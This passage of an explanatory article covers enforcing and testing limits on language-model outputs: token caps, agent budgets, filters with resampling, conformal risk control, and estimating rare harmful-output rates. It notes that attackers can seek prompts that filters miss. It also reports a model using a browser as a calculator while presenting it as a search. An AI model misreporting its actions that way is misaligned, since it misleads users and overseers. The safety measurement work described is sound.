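The limits also failed to generalize in some of Hounie and colleagues' experiments. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the safety data released with Safe RLHF, limits on every example changed the losses on the training prompts but barely changed the losses on new ones. They then switched to the larger, more carefully filtered dataset used in the tests above. In another experiment, with preference data, the limits made the model rank 5% more of the training pairs correctly, but no more of the new pairs.

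The 600 new prompts in the successful safety test all came from the same three categories as the training prompts: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. The near-perfect refusal rate therefore may not hold for other kinds of harm, or for prompts written to defeat the training.

### Why training alone cannot reach zero

Even on a training prompt, no amount of training can make a forbidden output impossible. At each step, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

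P(token k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V))

The softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e^z, where z is the token's logit. Since e^z is positive for every finite z, every token has a positive probability. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. This is true for all finite values of the network's parameters, so larger multipliers or more data can't change it.

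For many texts, the probability is too small to matter. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and scores that differ by at most 30, the least likely token still has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A text of 50 such tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰.

But once an output has begun to comply with a harmful request, the remaining tokens may be likely ones. Suppose the model begins to comply once in a million attempts and then writes something harmful half the time. The probability of a harmful output is one in two million, and a million attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

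Training on sampled outputs would rarely include such an output, since only about one in 16,000 batches of 128 outputs would contain one. Limits on given texts avoid this problem, because the program can calculate a text's probability without the model having to write it. But these limits cover only the texts in the dataset.

The program that draws the tokens can set a probability to exactly zero. In Hounie and colleagues' safety test, it drew only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which made any text containing another token impossible. But this rule selects tokens by how probable they are, not by whether they break a limit. It excludes many harmless texts and still allows a harmful output if every token in it is among the top 50 at its step.

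## What can enforce a limit on each output as it is generated?

The program that draws a model's tokens can enforce a length limit on every output, because it can stop drawing tokens at the limit. It can also withhold any output that a filter or cost model scores above a threshold. This limits only the scores of the outputs it releases, so how much harm it prevents depends on how accurate the scores are.

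### What a token cap costs

A token cap ends generation once an output reaches a fixed number of tokens. With a cap of 2,000, no output can be longer than 2,000 tokens, whatever the prompt and however the model was trained. Training alone can't guarantee this, because a trained model still gives almost every continuation some probability.

A cap can leave an answer unfinished. Reasoning models write out their working first, so a cap can end the output before the answer begins. OpenAI warns developers that a capped response may contain no visible text, although they still pay for the reasoning. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer when starting out.

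In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy depends on the cap. They sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and from a version they had trained to work within a budget.

| Cap in tokens | Original model | BudgetThinker |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| 4,000 | 23.3% | 23.8% |
| 6,000 | 25.7% | 25.6% |
| 10,000 | 28.9% | 28.9% |

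Lowering the cap from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 roughly halved the original model's accuracy. Training for the budget recovered little of the loss on these hard problems.

### Forced endings and control tokens

When the reasoning reached the cap, the program added a short text that closed the reasoning and introduced a final answer, then allowed up to 50 more tokens. The whole output is therefore still strictly limited, to slightly more than the cap. The losses in the table would probably have been larger if the program had stopped the output at the cap.

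Forced answers are often right on easier problems. An early version of BudgetThinker, trained only with a budget of 6,000 tokens, finished within 2,000 tokens on just 47.0% of MATH-500 problems, but 79.6% of its answers at that cap were right. Even if every answer that finished in time was right, the other 32.6% must have been forced, so at least six in ten forced answers were right. In many of these cases the model had probably found the answer and was still checking it.

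BudgetThinker also shows the model how much of its budget remains. The program inserts a special control token after every eighth of the budget, so with 2,000 tokens there is one every 250. The model first learns what these tokens mean from worked solutions, then practices with reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 0.7, the correct format earns 0.15, and length earns up to another 0.15, in proportion to

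max(1 − γd², 0)

Here d is the relative difference between the output's length and the budget, and γ is 1 below the budget and 16 above it. An output 10% over the budget keeps 84% of the length reward, and one 25% over gets none. But a right answer in the correct format receives a total reward of at least 0.85 at any length, while a wrong answer receives at most 0.3. The reward therefore permits overruns, and the cap guarantees the limit on each output.

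The next table shows how the finished model did on MATH-500.

| Budget in tokens | Finished within the budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 87.4% |

Without the cap, one output in five would have exceeded the smallest budget. On MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, BudgetThinker was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the original model under the same caps. Versions trained without control tokens, or with one every 50 tokens, did worse.

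### Training under a shared cap

Training with a cap can also make a model briefer. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts three problems in each training prompt and has the model solve them in one output, capped at, for example, 5,120 tokens. The reward is the share of right answers plus a bonus for format, with no length penalty. But a long solution to the first problem can still lower the reward by leaving too few tokens for the third, whose answer then counts as wrong. The cap strictly limits the whole output, though one solution can use most of the tokens if the other two are short.

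The trained models also wrote shorter outputs when they received one problem at a time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens on five mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy rose on three of them and fell on two, including AIME 2025, where it dropped from 40.0% to 33.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and was more accurate on all five.

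This brevity is a tendency that nothing enforces once the cap is removed. On AIME 2025, the smaller model still averaged 3,173 tokens per problem, nearly twice an equal share of the 5,120-token cap.

When Yang and colleagues penalized every token instead of imposing a hard constraint, outputs became extremely short and accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that hard constraints are fundamentally better than length penalties, but their comparison supports this only for penalties on every token. In LACONIC, the penalty begins only above the budget, and training was stable.

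### Asking for a length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, train a model to follow a length stated in its prompt, such as "Think for 1,024 tokens." The exact version is L1-Exact, the method that Liu and colleagues compared with LACONIC. For an output of n tokens and a requested length of N, it receives a reward of

1 − α · |N − n| if the answer is right, and −α · |N − n| if it is wrong

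with α = 0.0003. A miss of 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3, so a right answer that misses by 1,000 tokens still scores far above a wrong one of exactly the right length.

The maximum version, L1-Max, treats N as an upper limit. A wrong answer scores zero at any length, and a right answer scores

α · (N − n) + 0.5, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

If α is again 0.0003, a right answer scores 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens under the limit, 0.5 at the limit and 0.2 when it is 1,000 over. Because the penalty is gradual, L1-Max learns a soft limit rather than a strict maximum. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this penalty so that the model could learn from overruns, and so that a right answer slightly over the limit would still score higher than a wrong one.

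On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's mean output length differed from the requested length by about 3%, but outputs that were too long offset those that were too short in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18.4%, or about 190 tokens for a request of 1,024. By Markov's inequality, applied to the squared error, up to about 14% of outputs could have missed the requested length by half or more.

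| Type of question | Error of the mean length | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

More training reduced the spread on mathematics by almost half, but the error of the mean stayed at about 3%, so the mean alone would not have shown the improvement. The extra training also slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths. The errors on general knowledge were largest when long outputs were requested. More reasoning is of little use there, which suggests that many of those outputs were too short. Aggarwal and Welleck report these errors only for the exact version, so the results don't show how often L1-Max exceeds its limit.

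A model that plans for a length can still do better under a tight cap than one that the program interrupts. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of S1, which forces an ending when the tokens run out. Aggarwal and Welleck say this is partly because S1's outputs often stop mid-reasoning.

### Which of the providers' settings are caps

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer both hard caps and softer targets, according to their documentation and users' reports from 2026.

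| Provider | Hard cap | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `max_tokens`, for each request | `effort` and `task_budget` |
| OpenAI | `max_output_tokens`, for each response | `reasoning.effort` |
| Google | The output limit of each call | `thinkingLevel` and `thinkingBudget` |

Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide describes `max_tokens` as a hard cap on reasoning and answer tokens combined, and `effort` as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. OpenAI's cap also includes reasoning tokens, and its effort setting only "guides the model on how much to think."

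Gemini calls have an output limit that stops generation, but the thinking budget is only a target. Google notes that its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models "might overflow or underflow the token budget," depending on the prompt, and Google Cloud calls the budget a "soft upper limit." In the developer-forum thread *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had used up its output limit on reasoning. The reply recommended a lower thinking budget, which the model could still exceed.

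A model given a target can still produce extreme outputs. In another forum post, *thinkingLevel*, a developer reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes spent more than 60,000 tokens reasoning about trivial prompts with the thinking level set to low. Some of these calls returned no answer. The report comes from a single user, who suspected that a search tool might have bypassed the setting.

### Budgets for agents

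An agent can make many calls to the model during a task, so its total output can exceed the cap on each call. Ten calls capped at 64,000 tokens each can produce 640,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget shared by all the calls in one task. The model sees a running countdown that covers its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. In one example, three calls use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, leaving 81,000. The documentation calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap," because the model may overrun it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. For a strict limit, Anthropic recommends combining it with `max_tokens`, which still applies to each call separately.

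A developer's program can cap the output of a whole task by adding up the tokens used so far and setting each call's cap to whatever remains. If the task's cap is 100,000 tokens and 70,000 have been used, the next call can produce at most 30,000. An average budget of 100,000 tokens per task does not limit each call this way. If 99 tasks use 50,500 tokens each, the hundredth can use 5 million and the average will still be below 100,000.

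Agents can learn to use fewer resources, but not reliably enough to replace the cutoff. Lamb and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, where an agent writes programs to carry out requests in simulated apps. At every turn, the prompt stated the total and remaining budget, measured in tokens, tool calls or turns. Even with this information, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs before training.

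In two of their methods, the separate constraint for each budget is a chance constraint, which limits only the probability of exceeding that budget. Runs on hard tasks can therefore still exceed it if enough runs on easy tasks with the same budget stay within it.

They also compared simpler ways to treat over-budget runs during training. The table shows how far each method's rate of success within the budget fell below the best method's, averaged over eight experiments.

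| Treatment of overspending in training | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stop the run at the budget | 7.56 |
| Let it finish and score it 0 | 3.33 |
| Let it finish and score it −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned penalty for overspending, plus a penalty for its size | 2.92 |

Stopping training runs at the budget ensures that they all comply, but the model never learns from what happens beyond the budget. A score of −1 generally produced the best compliance when no cutoff applied, but it also led to fewer successes, possibly because the agents became too cautious near the limit.

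The trained agents adapted to tight budgets by making more tool calls per turn, up to about 1.9 with ten turns available, compared with about 1.5 with 32. But no method stayed within budget in every run, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Most comparisons used a single training run per method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Filtering and resampling

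The simplest way to enforce a limit on content is to check each output before returning it. A filter scores the finished output, and if the score is too high, the program discards the output and samples another. This limits the filter's score on every returned output as strictly as a token cap limits length, but a violation can still reach the user if the filter mistakenly gives it a low score.

Suppose a fraction v of outputs violate a rule, the filter misses a fraction m of violations, and it wrongly rejects a fraction f of acceptable outputs. The share of violations among accepted outputs is

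v · m / (v · m + (1 − v) · (1 − f))

If v and m are both 1% and f is zero, the share is 0.0001 / 0.9901, or about 1 in 10,000. Wrong rejections remove acceptable outputs from the total, which raises the share only slightly, to about 1 in 9,400 when f is 5%.

This calculation assumes that every prompt has the same 1% chance of a violation. If violations are concentrated on a few prompts, resampling can undo the filter's benefit. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a violation and the rest never do. For each of those prompts, the program resamples until the filter misses a violation, which takes 100 attempts on average, and then returns that violation. As a result, 1% of returned outputs are violations, the same as without a filter.

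Limiting the number of attempts and then returning a fixed refusal avoids this. The table shows the share of violations among everything the program returns, assuming the filter's misses are independent and the filter never rejects an acceptable output.

| Attempts before refusing | Violations spread evenly over prompts | Violations all on 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
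| 5 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| No limit | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Allowing fewer attempts is safer but produces more unnecessary refusals if the filter rejects acceptable outputs. The filter's misses may also be correlated. If it fails to recognize one kind of harm, it can miss most outputs of that kind, and attackers can look for prompts that produce them. A miss rate measured on ordinary violations is then a poor estimate of the miss rate on those outputs.

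### Tracking a safety budget during generation

A program can also act before the output is complete. InferenceGuard, a method from 2025, tracks the remaining safety budget as the model writes and is designed to keep outputs within that budget with near certainty.

The program can track an output's budget the same way it tracks an agent's tokens. Suppose an output has a budget of 10 and the text so far has used 7. If one possible next passage would use 2 and another 5, the program can rule out the second. McMahan and Zhu's policy for keeping every run within its limit also depends on what the run has already used.

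Enforcing a limit during generation requires a cost model that can judge unfinished text, which a filter does not need. This is difficult because a harmless opening may lead to a harmful ending. There must also always be some way to finish within the remaining budget, such as a zero-cost refusal. If passages can have negative costs, safe passages can offset a harmful one in the same output. If the method penalizes continuations that exceed the budget instead of excluding them, there is still some chance that an output will exceed it.

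Tests in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* suggest that judging unfinished text is difficult. The tests compared three methods that guide a model token by token. The best method used a network trained to predict how the rest of the output would score. Another applied a model trained on complete outputs to unfinished ones and was much less helpful.

### Calibrating an average cost with LARA

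The same paper proposes LARA, which also works during generation but limits only the mean cost. Like Safe RLHF, it scores outputs by r − λc. A higher λ never raises the expected cost of the best policy for that score, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the λ at which the mean cost just meets the limit.

With best-of-N sampling, LARA returns the candidate with the highest value of this score, rather than the highest reward. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 5 and a cost of +3, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. Their scores are 3.2 and 2.2, so LARA returns the first, even though a cost above zero counts as unsafe. A filter that rejects candidates with costs above zero would return the second.

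LARA's theory assumes the reward and cost models are fixed, their scores are bounded, and some policy has a mean cost strictly below the limit. The calibration prompts must also resemble those users will send. Even then, the theorem describes a policy that reweights every possible output, and best-of-N only approximates that policy. For token-by-token methods, the paper calls the calibrated λ a heuristic, because the exact rule would require averaging over all possible continuations at each step.

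In the experiments, best-of-N met the mean limit at about the calibrated λ. Smaller values exceeded the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. A separate pair of reward and cost models also rated the outputs at λ = 0 as highly harmful and those at the calibrated value as much safer. But when GPT-4o mini judged the same outputs, its harmlessness ratings barely changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models. Alternatively, some of the reduction in cost may reflect what cost models measure more than how harmful the outputs are.

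## How can the violations that an average hides be measured and bounded?

Testers can bound the rate of rare violations by sampling enough outputs and counting the violations among them. Very rare violations would require an impractical number of outputs, so researchers also use methods that make rare outputs more common in the test, or extrapolate from smaller tests. All these methods give rates for a particular set or mix of prompts, so none can guarantee a low rate for every new prompt a user might write.

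### What to report beside the mean

Suppose a tester samples 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and scores each violation 1 and every other output 0. One violation among the 100,000 outputs raises the mean by 0.00001. If the tester instead used a graded harm score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.0003, or about 30 times the effect of that violation.

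The table shows what other statistics add in three cases.

| Violations | Mean cost | Share over the limit | 99th percentile | Share on the worst prompt | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100, on 100 different prompts | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100, all on one prompt | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Of these statistics, only the share on the worst prompt differs between the last two cases. The 99th percentile misses all the violations because they make up less than 1% of outputs, but the 99.95th percentile would be 1 in both of those cases. The largest cost reveals even a single violation, but it tends to rise as testers draw more outputs, so it means little without the sample size.

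The worst prompt in a test can look worse than it is. If every one of the 1,000 prompts had a true violation rate of 1%, the worst would typically show five or six violations in 100 outputs by chance. Measuring the worst prompts again on new outputs corrects this.

### The rule of three

If a fraction p of outputs are violations, the chance that n independent outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

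(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

At any higher rate, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Violations in a billion outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

If the sample contains violations, the bound is the highest violation rate at which a sample of size n would have that many or fewer at least 5% of the time. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a general form of this bound. One violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

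The formula also lets a tester bound a percentile using the largest value in a sample. The chance that 3,000 outputs are all shorter than the true 99.9th percentile is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who samples 3,000 outputs can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all outputs are longer than the longest one in the sample.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests on past conversations can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior that occurs at that rate would appear about 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

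The outputs must also be independent, and outputs to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Three million clean outputs could be 3,000 outputs to each of 1,000 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always produced a violation, a random set of 1,000 prompts would still have a 37% chance of including none of them. The one-in-a-million bound requires a new prompt for each output.

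### A separate limit for each of 1,000 prompts

Now suppose each of 1,000 given prompts must have a violation rate below 1%, and the tester wants 95% confidence that all of them do. For a single prompt, about 300 clean outputs would be enough. With 1,000 prompts, each test may wrongly pass a prompt at most 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005 of the time, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%. The number of clean outputs per prompt is then

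−log(0.00005) / 0.01 ≈ 9.9 / 0.01 = 990

That is about 990,000 outputs in total. Testing 1,000 prompts instead of one raises the number of outputs per prompt by a factor of only 3.3, because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of prompts.

A good model could easily fail this test. If every prompt had a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, only 37% of the prompts would produce 990 outputs without a violation. To have a 95% chance of passing on every prompt, the model would need a violation rate of at most about one in 20 million outputs. A practical test would have to allow a few violations per prompt and draw more outputs to compensate.

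### Conformal risk control

The calculations so far test a fixed model. Conformal methods instead use a test sample to choose a setting, such as the strictness of a filter, and guarantee the result on new prompts. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version.

Let Lᵢ(s) be the loss on prompt i when the filter has strictness s. The loss could be 1 if the program returns a violation and 0 if it returns an acceptable output or a refusal. It must never exceed some number B, and it must never rise as the filter becomes stricter. With n calibration prompts and a target of α, the method chooses the lowest strictness at which

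(L₁(s) + … + Lₙ(s) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α. The theorem also makes a minor continuity assumption and requires the strictest setting to meet the target on every prompt, as a setting that refuses everything would. For a target of 1% and losses of 0 or 1, the chosen setting is allowed at most nine violations on a sample of 999 prompts and none on a sample of 99. With fewer than 99 prompts, the program has to use the strictest setting.

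The proof treats the new prompt's loss as already known and takes the lowest strictness at which the average loss over all n + 1 prompts is at most α. The method's choice is at least this strict because it replaces the unknown loss with B, the worst possible value. The prompts must also be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new prompt is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that strictness is the average loss over all of them, which is at most α.

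The guarantee is an average because the last step treats the new prompt as a random draw from the whole group. A 1% violation rate could therefore mean that 1% of prompts always produce violations.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With 99 clean calibration prompts, the expected violation rate is at most 1%, but the chosen filter's rate could be higher. Vovk's result gives a 95% upper bound of 3% for that filter, the same as the rule of three.

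The condition that stricter filters never raise the loss can fail in practice, because when a filter rejects one output and the program samples another, the replacement may be worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for such cases.

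### Conformal control of the tail

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction of cases. The method draws a set of candidate outputs for each calibration prompt and has people rate how toxic each one is. It then keeps only the candidates that an automatic scorer rates below a threshold. The prompt's loss is the worst human rating among those kept, or zero if there are none. Raising the threshold can only add candidates, so the loss never falls, as the method requires, even when the scorer disagrees with people.

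For each threshold, the program estimates the CVaR of these losses and adds a margin for sampling error. It selects the highest threshold for which this upper bound stays within the target at that threshold and at every lower one. As the number of calibration prompts grows, the probability that the true CVaR is within the target approaches or exceeds the chosen confidence level, such as 95%. HC-RLHF's test gives a similar assurance about the mean. Chen and colleagues also describe two versions that are valid for finite samples but more conservative.

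They tested the method on Llama 2 7B's outputs for 10,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and the rest for testing, and tried to control the mean toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outputs. All three versions met their targets. But the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity model, and the automatic scorer was a deliberately biased version of that model, so the test shows that the statistics work but not how well the method handles real human judgments. The program had to sample more outputs before one passed when the two scorers agreed less.

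The theorem covers outputs chosen from a candidate set like those used in calibration. For deployment, Chen and colleagues suggest a procedure that needs less computation, in which the program samples until an output passes. If the program has no limit on the number of samples, prompts that counted as refusals in calibration will eventually receive an answer, and the theorem does not strictly cover those answers.

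### Why each new prompt cannot have its own guarantee

The conformal literature calls a guarantee for each individual input a conditional guarantee. Vovk proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. If a method must keep its error rate below, say, 5% for almost every input and for every possible distribution, the range it predicts for a numerical outcome is infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

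The proof relies on a finite sample almost never containing the exact input in question, so the data cannot rule out that outcomes differ for that input. By the same reasoning, a filter with such a guarantee would have to refuse nearly every new prompt. The exception is an input that recurs often enough to have its own calibration data.

A tester can draw a thousand outputs from a language model for the same prompt, whereas a doctor sees only one outcome per patient in the medical cases that usually illustrate this problem. The 990-output test above therefore gives a guarantee for each of its 1,000 prompts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee doesn't cover any other prompts.

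Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population, which is weaker than a guarantee for each individual. A simple way to keep the error rate at or below α in every such group is to keep the overall rate at or below αδ. Even if all the errors fell in one group of size δ, that group's error rate would be at most αδ / δ = α. They proved that no assumption-free method can do substantially better.

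To keep violations below 1% in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of prompts, the overall rate would have to be 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 outputs with no violations.

The usual compromise is to choose groups in advance, for example by topic or language, and calibrate each separately. Vovk showed that the conformal guarantee then holds within each group. With 20 groups and the same joint 95% confidence as before, a tester would need about 600 clean outputs per group to show that each group's violation rate is below 1%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other partial solutions, such as requiring errors to balance out under chosen weightings of the inputs. The guarantee within each group is still an average, so it can hide a small set of bad prompts that nobody thought to separate.

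### Making rare outputs more common in the test

Sampling one output per prompt can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without any tricks to get around their safety training. The table shows how many questions produced a harmful output when the model wrote one output using the most probable token at each step, and how many did in 10,000 random samples per question.

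| Model | One output | At least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write an output, that output counts as one thousandth of an output. With 1,000 samples per question, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Some estimates were as low as a few in a trillion, far too rare to check by ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights.

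The estimates varied greatly with wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful output was about one in a million. The worst of 25 rewordings, none of them written as an attack, raised it to 19%. We may therefore learn little about one wording from a per-prompt guarantee for another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates the probability of rare outputs by changing the prompts to make those outputs more common. The method needs only prompts and outputs. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the longest outputs, and the shortest of those outputs sets a cutoff. It then varies the kept prompts, accepts only variations whose outputs are at least as long as the cutoff, and repeats the process. For one Nemotron model, the first cutoff was 637 tokens and the second was 1,267, and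 93% of the third set of prompts produced outputs that reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an output that long was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%.

The same procedure gave about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3% for GPT-5.4, both at high reasoning settings. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's outputs that reached the cap, hidden reasoning used every token and left no visible answer. Another 2026 paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, searches for rare events among the model's internal activations instead of its prompts.

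### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single output for that prompt shows the unwanted behavior. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high those probabilities will be in a larger set of prompts.

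Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, suggests that log(−log Q(n)) should fall along a straight line as log n grows. Fitting this line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extending it gives estimates of Q(n) for larger n.

For example, suppose a test gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 2,400 for 100,000 prompts. These forecasts are sensitive to the few prompts they rely on. If Q(1,000) had been about three times as high, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 400.

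In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts, were too low 72% of the time.

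The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 3,000. Forecasts of another quantity, the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test prompts.

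Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact harmful text, which a program can compute without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and checked whether each contained a keyword. The forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right in three of four cases. Angell and colleagues propose using their importance sampling method to measure harm more directly than by the probability of an exact text.

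Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of prompts at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation, but a billion prompts is a million times as many as 1,000. They also assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution.

### When users write different prompts

All the bounds and forecasts above depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose attacks make up 0.01% of test prompts and succeed 10% of the time, and nothing else causes violations. The violation rate in testing is then one in 100,000. If attacks make up 1% of users' prompts, the rate is one in 1,000. If no kind of prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the violation rate rises at most k-fold, but people who look for weaknesses can make some prompts vastly more common.

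The Nemotron model's 0.93% came from near-random prompts built with another model's vocabulary. With prompts built from the model's own vocabulary, 54.5% of outputs reached 20,000 tokens. The paper therefore uses its figures to compare models, not to estimate the rates users would see.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they compare the predicted rates with the actual ones. According to OpenAI, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

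The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the change in prompts alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging for common misbehavior between similar models, but it doesn't cover failures too rare to appear in the sample. Across all 20 categories, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

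### When the scorer is wrong

If a scorer detects only a fraction d of violations and finds none in n outputs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3 / (d · n). With a scorer that detects half of violations, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes six million outputs instead of three million. If the scorer never detects some kind of violation, no number of outputs gives a bound for that kind. Testers can estimate d by adding known violations to the sample, but as with a filter's miss rate, the estimate may not hold for other kinds of violation.

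False alarms matter more as violations become rarer. In a million outputs with one real violation, a scorer that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs raises about 1,000 false alarms, so people have to check what it flags. False alarms can also distort the results of repeated sampling. With 10,000 outputs per question, a judge that wrongly flagged one output in 10,000 would find a "harmful" output for 63% of questions even if the model never wrote one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible, but its false alarm rate for Olmo-3-7B must have been well below one in 10,000, since it flagged outputs for only 17.9% of questions.

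Comparing predictions with later measurements does not reveal these errors if the same scorer produces both. Williams and colleagues use the same automated graders before and after release, so a violation that the graders cannot detect would be missing from both the predicted and the measured rates, and the prediction would still look accurate.
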